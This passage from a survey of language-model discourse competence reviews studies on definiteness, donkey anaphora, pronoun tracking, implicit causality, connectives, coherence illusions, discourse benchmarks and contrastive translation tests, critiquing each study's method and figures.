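A model might never write either of two fixed continuations, so Schuster and Linzen also let the models continue the contexts freely, starting from "The". In 52% of cases, GPT-3 referred back to an entity the context had introduced, and in 21% it referred to one the context had ruled out. For GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the figures were 44% and 22%. For example, given a context in which Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote that the bag "is not stuffed".

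### One dog or two

A model that fails such items could be missing any of several rules. In *LIEDER*, Zhu and Frank (2024) built a dataset that separates four of these rules.

- Existence: "the dog" and "the dogs" need something for the phrase to refer to.
- Uniqueness: "the dog" needs exactly one dog in the discourse.
- Plurality: "the dogs" needs more than one.
- Novelty: each new "a dog" introduces a new dog.

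Every item crosses four contexts with a singular and a plural continuation.

| Context | "The dog is very cute." | "The dogs are very cute." |
|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog. | Fits | Odd |
| John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog. | Fits | Odd |
| John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too. | Odd | Fits |
| John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either. | Odd | Odd |

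Three of the eight combinations fit and five are odd. A model should give each fitting combination a higher probability than each odd one. This makes 15 comparisons, each of which depends on particular rules. Zhu and Frank tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from Meta, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two OpenAI base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. They also had 80 people rate the continuations from 1 to 7.

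All the models did well on existence, rarely preferring "The dog" after a context with no dogs, and nearly all their choices with "The dogs" were also right. They had trouble with "The dog" when John and Mark each own one. It should be less probable then than when only John owns a dog. People's ratings fit this pattern for 75% of the items, and Llama 3 70B was the only model to beat chance on this comparison.

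A model could fail here because it lacks the uniqueness rule and so accepts "the dog" even when there are two dogs. Or it could lack the novelty rule and so take John's dog and Mark's dog to be the same animal. Zhu and Frank favour the second explanation. Their first argument is that the models preferred "The dog" to "The dogs" after contexts with one dog, which they take as evidence that the models know the uniqueness rule. But a model that knew only that "the dogs" needs several dogs would have the same preference, and they themselves list this comparison under plurality.

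Their better argument is that accuracy rose significantly when they changed the context to "Mark owns a different dog". A model with no uniqueness rule should have kept accepting "The dog" even when the context made it clear that there were two. However, the word "different" might also lower the probability of "The dog is very cute" for reasons unrelated to the number of dogs, so a neutral control continuation like Schuster and Linzen's would make the result more convincing.

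Zhu and Frank also found that the models preferred "The dog" when the clause that introduced the dog came second, closer to the continuation. People showed the same preference on most items. When Zhu and Frank reanalysed Schuster and Linzen's results, they found that the clause's position also affected accuracy, which may explain some of the failures to get all four orders right.

### "A farmer" and "every farmer"

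Like negation, the word "every" can keep a noun phrase from supplying an antecedent. "A farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest." is normal, but it becomes odd if "Every farmer" replaces "A farmer", because "every" makes a claim about each farmer without singling one out. Within the same sentence, a pronoun can still refer to each farmer in turn, as in "Every farmer worked in his field". The stretch of text where this works is called the scope of "every", and it ends with the sentence, while the scope of "a" has no such limit. Theories of dynamic semantics describe these facts by treating the meaning of a sentence as a change to the record of the discourse, in which "a farmer" leaves a lasting entry and "every farmer" leaves a temporary one.

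Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, tested whether models respect this difference. A simple comparison of "He dreamed of the harvest" after the two contexts would be too lenient, because "he" might be less likely after "every farmer" for all sorts of reasons. They wanted to know whether the sentence boundary does the damage, so each item also has single-sentence versions, such as "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest." Splitting the sentence in two should cost more with "every" than with "a":

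p(a, one sentence) − p(a, two sentences) < p(every, one sentence) − p(every, two sentences)

A model gets an item right if the inequality holds. The team tested four small Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, along with babbage-002 and davinci-002. They also recruited 104 people and kept the 85 who passed an attention check. Each person saw two sentences at a time and chose the more acceptable one. This is easier than satisfying the inequality, so the human and model scores are not quite comparable.

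In the test contrasting "a" with "every", the Llama models were right about 75% of the time and the OpenAI models less often, though still above chance. People were almost always right. The models did better than people on conditionals. "If John owns a donkey, he beats it" introduces no particular donkey, so "It is a big one" should not follow it, but can follow "John owns a donkey, and he beats it." The models made this distinction almost perfectly.

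The gap widened when the continuation was "He also feeds it". The theory rules this out after the conditional too, and the models' preferences matched it, but people preferred the version with the conditional. Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers carry the condition over into the next sentence, as if it read "in that case, he also feeds it". On these items, a model that scores perfectly by the theory's standard differs from human readers.

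The negation tests gave the clearest evidence of what the models relied on. "The farmer didn't own a cow" leaves no cow to refer to, but "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" implies that there is one, so the continuation "It was just away on the meadow" fits only the double negative. Three of the six models had trouble with this, and both 8-billion-parameter Llama models preferred the single negative. The researchers then put "In fact" before the continuation, which doesn't affect whether there is a cow. Most models now favoured the double negative, but all six also came to prefer "The farmer didn't own a cow" over "The farmer owned a cow" as the context, a mistake none of them had made before. People's choices hardly changed. The likely reason is that "in fact" tends to follow denials, and this association affected the models' choices more than whether the context implied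 a cow.

A last set of items used "or". In "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian", the pronoun is fine even though the manuscript appears only under a negation. Dropping "Either" changes nothing about the pronoun, but replacing "or" with "and" ruins the sentence. Since these sentences share neither context nor continuation, the researchers corrected for word frequency and length, using a score called SLOR:

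SLOR(s) = (log p(s) − Σ log p(w)) / |s|

Here p(s) is the model's probability for the sentence, p(w) is the frequency of each token on its own, and |s| is the number of tokens. With "Either", every model almost always chose the acceptable sentence. Without it, the models scored around chance against the "and" version, a comparison on which people did better. The models also preferred the odd "Either there was a manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" to the acceptable sentence without "Either". People showed no clear preference between those two sentences, so this result is weaker evidence against the models than the "in fact" result.

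### Tracking a person or repeating a pronoun

In all these tests, a model has to work out whether there is anyone or anything to refer to. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) sets an easier task, in which the text explicitly gives a person's pronoun and the model only has to reuse it. One item begins "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full" and ends with a sentence in which someone asks the accountant about "___ charges for preparing tax returns". The missing word is "her".

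A model that copies the last pronoun gets this right. To separate copying from keeping track of the accountant, the researchers inserted up to five sentences about someone else, for example "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early." Copying the last pronoun now gives "their", so that strategy's score falls from 100% to zero. The test fills the gap with each of four pronouns ("his", "her", "their" and the newly coined "xyr") and takes the most probable text as the model's answer, so random guessing scores 25%. Two people who each filled in 600 items were right 99.8% of the time.

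Most of the 37 models were either decoder-only or encoder-only. Decoder-only models, the type behind chatbots, predict each token from the text before it. Encoder-only models, such as Google's BERT, fill a gap using the text on both sides. With no intervening sentence, the best model, an encoder called MosaicBERT, reached 95% accuracy. Adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34 points on average. With five such sentences, MosaicBERT was right 87% of the time, while the decoder-only Llama-2-70B, which is 500 times its size, was right 37% of the time. The accuracy of chat models that answered prompts declined in the same way, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

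In 74–93% of the errors that the researchers could classify, the model either repeated the other person's pronoun or used the pronoun it would have chosen for an accountant without any context. In decoder-only models, repetition accounted for a growing share of errors as the researchers added sentences, levelling off just below 85%.

Gautam and colleagues point out that the right answer is always the first pronoun in the text, so a model could score 100% by copying that pronoun. MosaicBERT's 87% therefore does not prove that it kept track of the accountant. Llama's 37% is more informative, because copying the first pronoun would have scored higher.

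The repetition is more striking in a German version of the test, *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026), because German articles and nouns also mark gender. A text about *die Tierärztin*, a female vet, calls for *sie* ("she") even if no pronoun has appeared before. Seven models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, almost always chose the right one of the two traditional pronouns from this marking alone. Adding sentences about another person still made them much less accurate, although *die Tierärztin* appears only a few words before the gap. The models had used the same information in the simpler items, so forgetting the start of the text can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.3-70B repeated the other person's pronoun in 72% of its errors with one extra sentence and in 84% with five. Human annotators made no errors on 600 items.

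Mewes and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which are further trained to work through problems step by step. They cite a 2026 paper by Vagrant Gautam as evidence that these models barely beat chance on the English task when the text mentions other people. The title of Gautam's paper, however, states that training in step-by-step formal reasoning improves how models reason about pronouns. Both claims can be true if the models scored very low before that training.

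Tests of competition from other nouns gave different results. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on stories from classic reading experiments. In one, a mechanic kicks a metal chair and, about 15 sentences later, feels foolish for having kicked "the metal furniture". People read that phrase more slowly if the chair was mentioned much earlier, or if the story also mentions another piece of furniture, such as a wooden desk. The researchers used the models' surprisal at the phrase as a stand-in for reading time.

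Surprisal followed the human pattern in four of the five models for distance in the text and for whether the title had drawn attention to the antecedent. It did so in two models for distance in time and space within the story, and in none when the researchers varied the rival item and how typical the antecedent was of its category. So models don't show the expected effect of a rival noun, which slows people down, even though they are misled by rival pronouns that hardly affect people. However, each experiment used only 16 or 19 stories, and the largest model had 24 billion parameters.

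### Instruction tuning and model size

GPT-2, which showed only a weak implicit causality bias in 2020, was a small model without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on instructions and good responses. Later studies found a stronger bias in ChatGPT than in people. To find out whether size or tuning made the difference, Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues (2025) compared four models before and after tuning in *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models*.

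Their items were German versions of sentences such as "Lea fascinated Ted because …" and "Mia admired Max because …". After "because", people usually go on about the person who causes the feeling, meaning Lea and Max. After "and so", they usually go on about the person who has the feeling, meaning Ted and Mia. The models wrote full continuations, 6,080 each, and a program identified whom the continuation was about. (*Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) studies similar verbs through metalinguistic prompts.)

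For each verb, the team calculated how often continuations referred back to the subject after "because" and after "and so". In people, verbs with a higher rate after "because" tend to have a lower rate after "and so", with a correlation of −0.94 across verbs. A model that ignored the verb would have a correlation near zero.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.07 | −0.16 |
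| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Tuning made every model except the smallest behave much more like people, though the largest overshot in some respects. After "and so", the tuned Mistral model continued with the subject of "admired"-type verbs 96% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

The second experiment tested coherence with prompts that stopped at a comma ("Lea fascinated Ted, …"), so the model had to choose the connective and thus the coherence relation. People gave an explanation 81% of the time. The untuned models did so in 15–17% of cases and often continued with "while" or "but" instead. After tuning, the smallest model gave explanations in 12% of cases, while the others rose to between 41% and 93%, with Mistral the highest. Kankowski and colleagues infer that a model learns about the verbs in its original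 training and that tuning brings out this knowledge. The smallest model would then have failed to improve because it lacked that knowledge.

The design does not rule out other explanations. Only the tuned models received a short instruction to continue the sentence, so part of the difference could come from the prompt. The only model above 8 billion parameters also came from a different company, with different training data. The untuned Llama 8B did not distinguish the two kinds of verb after "because", although the much older GPT-2 had done so in English. The language, the choice of verbs or the use of whole generated sentences may therefore have hidden some of what the untuned models had learned.

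Kim and Davis (2025) found no such benefit from size or tuning on a different test, reported in *Discourse Sensitivity in Attraction Effects*. In the ungrammatical "The waitress who sat near the girls were unhappy", people tend to read "were" faster than they would if "girls" were "girl", because they briefly take the plural "girls" as the subject. The effect disappears when commas around "who sat near the girls" turn the clause into an aside. Among 25 models, those trained on dialogue mostly reproduced this effect of the commas. Most of the others did not, whatever their size, and instruction-tuned models did no better overall than untuned ones. Kim and Davis measured surprisal at the verb, while Kankowski and colleagues analysed what the models wrote, so tuning may change what a model writes next without making its word-by-word predictions more human.

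## Controlled tests of coherence and discourse relations

A text can make no sense even when every pronoun is clear, because its sentences don't follow from one another. The usual test for this was to shuffle a text's sentences and check whether a model could distinguish the result from the original. Beyer and colleagues used this test as a baseline for their more specific ones, with two small models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT (a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations).

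### Shuffled sentences

In one of the 1,871 stories, the narrator's friends love dancing at a club and keep inviting the narrator. The narrator finally goes, dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe. The story ends, "The next weekend, I was asked to please stay home."

GPT-2 assigned higher surprisal to the shuffled version than to the original for 86% of the stories. The researchers then left the last sentence in place, shuffled only the sentences before it, and compared the surprisal of the last sentence alone. GPT-2's score fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing. For dialogues, the score fell from 96% to 72%.

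Neither result is easy to interpret. Shuffling a whole story breaks many links between sentences. A pronoun may come before its antecedent, an effect may come before its cause, or the opening line may end up in the middle, and a model can pass by reacting to any one of these. Shuffling only the context may break none of the links that matter to the last sentence. In the dancing story, the toe is broken before the friends ask the narrator to stay home, whatever the order of the earlier sentences. Beyer and colleagues read through their items and found that the last sentence sometimes still made sense after the shuffled context, so a model that scores 50% on such items may be judging them correctly.

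### One change at a time

The other tests change one specific thing and measure surprisal where the change should have an effect.

| What differs between the versions | Where the test compares surprisal | GPT-2 | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible or an implausible ending to a story | The ending | 61% | 57% |
| The right or the wrong noun phrase in place of a pronoun | The words after the noun phrase | 59% | 57% |
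| A pronoun or a repeated noun phrase, in newspaper text | The second sentence | 53% | 44% |
| The same, in fiction | The second sentence | 42% | 36% |
| One speaker or two speakers making contradictory remarks | The second remark | – | 59% |

In the implausible ending to the dancing story, the friends decide to keep inviting the narrator, who is "so much fun". GPT-2's 61% is modest, but random guessing would seldom exceed 52% on 1,871 stories.

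The second row uses the Winograd sentences about councilmen and demonstrators. When the researchers compared the whole sentences, including the inserted noun phrases, GPT-2 scored only 53%. Measuring only the words "feared violence" leaves out any general preference for one noun phrase over the other.

In the third test, a text mentions "a man at the top of the ladder" and continues either with "you can't see him yet" or with the same clause repeating the whole description instead of "him". Beyer and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to capture the stronger link that a pronoun makes with its context. The scoring method may partly explain this result, because it averages surprisal over tokens. Once a model has read the first words of a repeated phrase, the rest are easy to predict, which lowers the average for the version that repeats the description. That version is also more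 clumsy than incoherent.

The speaker test keeps both remarks the same and adds or removes a marker showing that the speaker has changed. A person who claims to be a nurse and then a kindergarten teacher seems inconsistent, whereas two people can have different jobs. The second remark should therefore be more surprising without the marker. The researchers acknowledge that some items are flawed. In one, a speaker mentions using "my nurse skills" as a volunteer, which a kindergarten teacher could well do.

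They tested connectives on speeches from the European Parliament, replacing the original connective with one of six others and comparing the surprisal of the text that followed. In one item, "We were also outraged, however, at the tolerance of the left" becomes "We were also outraged, since, at the tolerance of the left".

GPT-2 did well when "since" referred to time, preferring the original in 96% of comparisons on average. The average was 78% when "since" gave a reason and 61% when "as" did. (The paper's text gives these two averages as 66% and 52%, apparently because it divides six scores by seven.) The lowest score for "as" was 28%, when the replacement was "since". Preferring "since" there is hardly a mistake, because both words can introduce a reason and "since" does so more clearly. GPT-2's 44% when "although" replaced the causal "as" is better evidence of a gap in its discourse knowledge,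 because "although" reverses the meaning.

Some of the high scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-2 scored 98–99% when "as" was a preposition, but replacing it with a conjunction usually makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a model could pass without understanding how the clauses relate. The item about outrage has the same problem, because "since" has no clause to introduce. Beyer and colleagues collected no human judgements, so they couldn't tell which items people would find easy.

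### Contrastive pairs from literary texts

Wang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Disco-Bench*, built a contrastive suite from mostly literary Chinese and English texts. It covers six kinds of cohesion, including repetition, ellipsis, reference and connectives. The paper's introduction gives a total of 1,294 items, but the counts in its description of the suite add up to 1,000.

One item on connectives comes from a reading test. A little princess escapes from a castle, and the next sentence is either "In the end she hid in the forest" or "However, she hid in the forest." The question is where she went. A model passes if it gives the right answer, "forest", a higher probability after the first version than after the second. But both versions state that she hid in the forest, so a careful reader would be equally confident after either version, and a model could fail the item because it understood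 the text.

A reference item works more like the English–Russian sets. In one example, King Ding looks at Qingshuang with a smile, and the next Chinese sentence omits its subject, as Chinese often does. The English translation has to supply one, and the candidates begin with "He" and "She". Only "He" is correct, because the sentence describes what the king thinks of Qingshuang. However, the published wrong candidate also reads "She think the Qingshuang", so a model could reject it for its grammar rather than its pronoun.

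The team trained mBART further on the translation task, and it ranked the right version higher in 93% of connective items and 96% of reference items. GPT-4 scored 45% on the connective items and 72% on the reference items. On the text-completion items, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 11% for connectives.

The team ranked mBART's candidates by probability but prompted the GPT models to choose, so these results don't establish the large gap it inferred between the GPT models and models trained on its literary data. Guessing between two candidates gives 50%, so poor handling of connectives can't explain a score of 11%. The prompts may have offered more than two candidates, or the models may have misinterpreted the task.

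### Inferring facts from a connective

In most tests of connectives, a model can rely on world knowledge. Someone who prefers Dubai to New York and hates snowy winters probably prefers Dubai *because* of the winters, and a model can infer that connective from facts about the two climates. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield et al., 2025) reverses the task by giving the model the connective and asking what it implies about something new to the model.

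The name comes from "wug", a word the psychologist Jean Berko invented for a 1958 study of how children learn language. The items are about wugs, daxes, feps and other invented things, so a model has no facts about them to rely on. The 740 items use 41 different connectives. Each item appears in 12 differently worded prompts, giving 8,880 questions in three families.

- Category. "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice" implies that daxes are wugs.
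- Time. "Wugfest happened even before Daxday took place" implies that Wugfest started first.
- Preference. A speaker prefers wugs to daxes and either loves or hates some property, such as being a leafy vegetable. The connective determines whether wugs have it.

The preference items are the most informative because changing either the connective or the verb reverses the answer.

| | "I love leafy vegetables" | "I hate leafy vegetables" |
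|---|---|---|
| "Because …, I prefer wugs to daxes" | Wugs are leafy vegetables | Wugs are not |
| "Although …, I prefer wugs to daxes" | Wugs are not | Wugs are leafy vegetables |

"Although" marks concession, meaning that something turns out contrary to expectation. For example, we would not expect someone who hates leafy vegetables to prefer one.

The team tested 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For 16 of them, it compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", right after the question. The other model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained further on step-by-step reasoning from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning before answering. Random guessing would score 50% on every test.

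Thirteen of the 17 models scored at least 5 points above chance on causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore", both for reasons and for results. Only the reasoning model exceeded 75% on both. Most models scored at chance on category items, but the reasoning model reached 82%. Models averaged 63% with "for example" and 53% with "for instance", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

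All 17 models, including the reasoning model, performed at chance on concession. Many scored below 50% when the sentence began with "although" or "even though".

The table suggests one reason for the low scores. A model that ignored the connective could assume that people prefer things with properties they love. It would get every "because" item right and every "although" item wrong, so some of the success on causal connectives may come from the same shortcut as the failures on concession. But if love and hate are equally common, a model that ignores the connective must average 50% over the two rows. The reasoning model scored above 75% on one and about 50% on the other, so the connective did affect its answers.

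Time items have another shortcut, which is to always name the event the sentence mentions first. This gives the right answer for 92.5% of items with connectives like "before" and "then", but for only 56.4% with connectives like "after" and "once". A high score on the first group is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the connective.

The five best models also did much worse on time items with "even though" than on other items where the second clause describes the earlier event. Brubaker and colleagues attribute this to the same difficulty with concession. Their example is "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place", and a person probably couldn't tell from this which event started first. They didn't test people on the questions, so we can't check this. They do note that brain-recording studies have found concessive connectives harder for people to process than causal ones.

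A connective's frequency in a large collection of web text did not predict how well models handled it, and neither larger size nor instruction tuning made a consistent difference. The reasoning model did better than the two versions of the same model without reasoning training, except on concession. But it also wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the other models had to answer at once, so this step may have helped as much as the training did.

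Brubaker and colleagues then replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale." Scores rose, and larger models now did better than smaller ones. The gain was smallest for concession, where models under 8 billion parameters still had particular trouble, even though the question, whether mangos are fruits, can be answered without the sentence. The concessive sentence seems to have made smaller models less likely to state a fact they had learned.

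Even so, models can use these connectives well in ordinary text. In Beyer and colleagues' test, GPT-2 preferred the original "although" to other connectives in 88% of comparisons where "although" marked concession. GPT-2 had real content on both sides of the connective and didn't have to answer a question. A model that can tell which connective suits two familiar statements may still be unable to infer an unfamiliar statement from the connective. The question format may also explain part of the difference. However, Yisong Miao and colleagues found in 2024 that, with real content, models answer follow-up questions about a discourse relation better when the text states the connective.

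### Contexts that make an incoherent text seem coherent

People misjudge coherence too. In one example, Megan ate a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning "Megan again ate an apple". The word "again" is wrong because she hadn't eaten an apple before. Readers often slow down less than they should at this sentence, apparently because an apple was mentioned earlier. Psychologists call this a coherence illusion.

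In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested for the illusion in ten models that handle Dutch, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They used texts from earlier reading experiments with *opnieuw* ("again") and *ook* ("too"). The first experiment with "again" has 36 sets of four texts, which differ in what Megan ate and what she did not eat. The table shows the average surprisal of the Dutch phrase for "an apple" in two of the models, GEITje (7 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million).

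| Megan ate | She did not eat | "Again ate an apple" | GEITje (bits) | GPT-Neo (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | Coherent | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| an apple | a pear | Coherent | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| a pear | an apple | Incoherent | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| a pear | a pear | Incoherent | 17.4 | 13.3 |

All ten models showed this order. The examples in the last two rows are both incoherent, but mentioning the apple that Megan did not eat lowered GEITje's surprisal by almost 9 bits, making the phrase about 460 times as probable. Takmaz and colleagues take this as evidence of a coherence illusion in the models.

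Plain repetition could have the same effect. Language models tend to give higher probability to any word already in the text, and "apple" has appeared before in the second-to-last row but not in the last. Takmaz and colleagues discuss this tendency and see it as related to the illusion. Removing "again" from both texts could separate the effect of repetition from that of coherence. If the difference stayed the same, coherence would not explain it. Zhang and colleagues' results with the metal-chair stories suggest that repetition is the cause, since the rival object there did not share the wording of the later phrase and had no clear effect.

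Comparing the two middle rows, where "apple" has appeared exactly once, is a fairer test of whether a model tracks what happened. Surprisal was higher for the incoherent version by 3.9 bits in GEITje and 0.9 bits in GPT-Neo. In the second experiment, a manager eats one fruit, an assistant eats another, and later the manager "again" eats an apple. The difference was 3.6 bits for GEITje and only 0.1 for GPT-Neo. The smaller model's probability for "apple" depended on whether an apple had been mentioned, and hardly at all on who had eaten it.

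Takmaz and colleagues compared the surprisal of these two models with people's eye movements on the same texts. In each "again" experiment, they used three measures of looking time, from the first glance at the critical phrase to the total time spent on it. Higher surprisal went with longer looking times in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the effect was small. Total time on the phrase was 7–14% longer when surprisal was one standard deviation higher.

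Much of this agreement comes from the design of the texts, because whether the fruit matches affects both people's reading times and the models' surprisal. When the researchers included the two matches as separate predictors, GEITje's surprisal predicted reading time in only one of six comparisons. GPT-Neo's did so in four, even though GPT-Neo was barely sensitive to who ate what. A good fit with reading times is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the story.

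The illusion shows up clearly in people's eye movements but less consistently in their ratings of how acceptable a text is. A matching but irrelevant fruit raised the ratings of incoherent texts in only one of the original "again" experiments. Surprisal doesn't measure this kind of explicit judgement, so the Dutch results can't show whether the models would recognise the error if asked.

### Benchmarks that ask for labels

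Two broad benchmarks from 2025 test discourse knowledge with labeling tasks or questions rather than contrastive pairs. They cover newer models and far more phenomena than the tests above. But a model can give a wrong answer because it misunderstood the text, or only because it used a label differently from the annotators.

*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) combines 52 existing datasets in 16 languages, with about 30,000 test items. It tests reasoning models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, without training them on the tasks. The table compares the best of these models with the best published system trained for the tasks. The scores for event order and dialogue are F1, which combines missed and false answers into one number.

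| Task | Best reasoning model | Best system trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with dates and times | 88 | – |
| Putting shuffled five-sentence stories fully in order | 77 | 89 |
| Finding the order of events close together in a news report | 43 | 70 |
| The same, for events far apart | 37 | 58 |
| Naming the relation between two passages, by annotation scheme | 37–57 | 65–83 |
| Finding and naming the links between remarks in a chat | 39 | 61 |

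Reasoning models did best at calculating with dates, which requires arithmetic more than discourse knowledge. Models without reasoning training scored only about 30% on this task. Longer reasoning consistently improved results on it and also helped with links between remarks in a chat, but on many other tasks models often wrote more without doing better.

Reasoning models were also good at restoring the order of stories. This requires placing every sentence correctly, which is much harder than preferring the original to a shuffled version, as GPT-2 did. Longer texts are harder to order, and the best reasoning model put only 18% of US research grant abstracts fully in order, compared with 31% for the best trained system.

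The reasoning models were clearly weak at naming relations. The task offers 17 labels, and the trained systems, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters, beat every reasoning model by a wide margin. Those systems had trained on thousands of examples of how annotators use the labels, which may explain much of their lead. The same weakness appeared in chat, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 66 on one set of conversations for finding which remark responds to which, but 39 when it also had to name the relation.

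GPT-5-mini correctly identified the function of the word "otherwise" in 36% of sentences when the prompt only listed the possible labels. On the same sentences, it got 72% right when the prompt also gave a definition and an example for each label. The first score therefore greatly understated how well the model could identify the word's function.

Li and Carenini write that models still lag behind humans on some of these tasks. They did not test people, however, and used agreement between the original annotators as a rough substitute for human scores.

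*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) tested GPT-5 and several smaller models in 12 languages on information that a text leaves implicit. In one passage, the sisal boom ends and the Mexican city of Mérida slows to a sleepier pace, and the model has to label the relation between the two as causal. GPT-5 chose the correct label from 17 options 48% of the time. Adding examples to the prompt had helped with "otherwise", but here it lowered accuracy to 38%.

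Another task gives the model two passages and asks which connective, if any, a person would insert between them. For "The French then moved" and "to capture Mexico City", the answer is "in order". GPT-5 scored 12% without examples and 23% with them. Several connectives often fit the same gap, so these scores may be low partly because the model chose a suitable connective that differed from the annotators' choice. A contrastive version could avoid this by pairing the annotators' connective with one that clearly doesn't fit.

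GPT-5 did better on a yes-or-no question about whether two phrases refer to the same thing, answering 73% correctly when the prompt included examples. Bu and colleagues deliberately made the items hard by taking the wrong pairs from the mistakes of an existing coreference program. But when asked to count how often a text mentions someone, including by pronoun, GPT-5 was right only 8% of the time. In "Kim said she liked to take photos of herself with her cat", for example, the count for Kim is 4. Many documents were much longer, with up to 20 mentions of one entity, so a model could link all but one mention correctly and still get the count wrong. Newer systems have since replaced GPT-5, so these scores describe the models of 2025.

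## Experiments that check the contrastive pairs themselves

A model can pick the right version of a text without the discourse knowledge the test is meant to measure, for example because the item was in its training data. It can also pick the wrong version because of an unusual word unrelated to the error being tested. Researchers have checked for both problems by running contrastive tests whose correct outcome they already knew, and by comparing contrastive scores with the same systems' performance on other tasks.

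### Testing for faults that systems do not have

Vamvas and Sennrich tested English–German translation systems for two faults that such systems rarely show. One is overusing *Ding* ("thing") in place of other nouns, a habit of spoken German. The other is putting a noun in the genitive, which sounds more educated, after a preposition that requires the dative. A sound test should therefore give scores close to 100% for both. For comparison, they also tested for two faults that do occur, dropping a negative prefix and leaving out a clause.

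They first made pairs in the usual way, by introducing the fault into a human translation, and then made a second set from the output of four commercial translation systems. They tested a 270-million-parameter system and a distilled 51-million-parameter one, which had learned from the larger system's translations rather than human ones.

| Correct choices (%) | Larger system, human-written pairs | Larger system, machine-written pairs | Distilled system, human-written pairs | Distilled system, machine-written pairs |
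|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse of *Ding* (implausible) | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive (implausible) | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Dropped negative prefix (plausible) | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Omitted clause (plausible) | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

The distilled system's 94.7% score gives a false positive. It implies that the system would write "thing" instead of the right noun in about one sentence in 19, but its actual translations do not show this pattern. Machine-written pairs largely remove the false positive.

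One example of what went wrong is the item with the English sentence "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." Each translation's score is its average log probability per token, so a score nearer zero means a more probable translation.

| Words for "the committee" and "the appointment" | Source of the pair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *der Ausschuss*, *die Ernennung* | Machine (identical to the tested system's own translation) | −0.09 |
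| *der Ausschuss*, *die Ding* | Machine, with the fault added | −1.25 |
| *das Gremium*, *die Personalie* | Human | −3.61 |
| *das Gremium*, *die Ding* | Human, with the fault added | −2.34 |

The human translator's nouns are good German, but the system assigns them low probability. Replacing *Personalie* with *Ding* raised the score, even though *die Ding* has the wrong gender. With nouns that the system would use, the correct version scored much higher than the incorrect one.

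Vamvas and Sennrich measure how far a test set lies from a system's own output and call the result distributional discrepancy. For each item, they take the score of the system's own translation, Ŷ, and subtract the score of whichever version in the pair the system prefers. They then average over the n items:

discrepancy = (1/n) Σ [score(Ŷ) − max(score(good), score(bad))]

In the example, the human-written pair contributes −0.09 − (−2.34) = 2.25 and the machine-written pair contributes 0. Over the whole *Ding* set, the distilled system's discrepancy was 2.5 for human-written pairs and 0.7 for machine-written ones. The measure is better suited to comparing two test sets on one system than to comparing systems.

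The example also shows why preferring a text differs from producing it. When a system translates freely, it continues from words it chose itself, but in a contrastive test it scores words that follow someone else's. If it would never write either version, its ranking of the two reveals little about its output. This problem is worst for distilled systems because they never trained on human translations.

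One weakness of machine-written sets is that they may be easier than human-written ones. The researchers kept only translations they could check automatically or by hand, and the genitive set shrank from 3,404 items to 635. In one lost item, a human had translated "land and temple" using the preposition *mitsamt* ("along with"), while the machine wrote a plain "and", which left no case ending to corrupt. The two *Ding* sets are almost equal in size, so the loss of difficult items can hardly explain the improvement there.

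Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a system will write, and human-written pairs for testing how it handles text it would not have written. Discourse knowledge involves understanding other people's texts, so human-written pairs remain relevant to it, as long as the two versions in a pair don't differ by a rare word.

### Choosing the right word and failing to write it

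Contrastive scores can also overstate how well a system translates. In *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) turned contrastive sets into translation tasks. The system translates the passage and gets credit if its output contains the right word and none of the wrong ones. In their German set, "it" becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* depending on the gender of the antecedent. They also used the English–Russian sets of Voita and colleagues.

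Two of their systems were trained on whole documents. One used every kind of document in the training data, while the other used only back-translated documents, which pair a human-written text in the target language with its machine translation into the source language.

| Score (%) | German pronouns, choosing | German pronouns, translating | Russian deixis, choosing | Russian deixis, translating |
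|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document training or context | 50.0 | 33.2 | 49.9 | 2.6 |
| Documents of every kind | 76.5 | 47.8 | 91.6 | 16.5 |
| Back-translated documents only | 77.9 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 16.9 |

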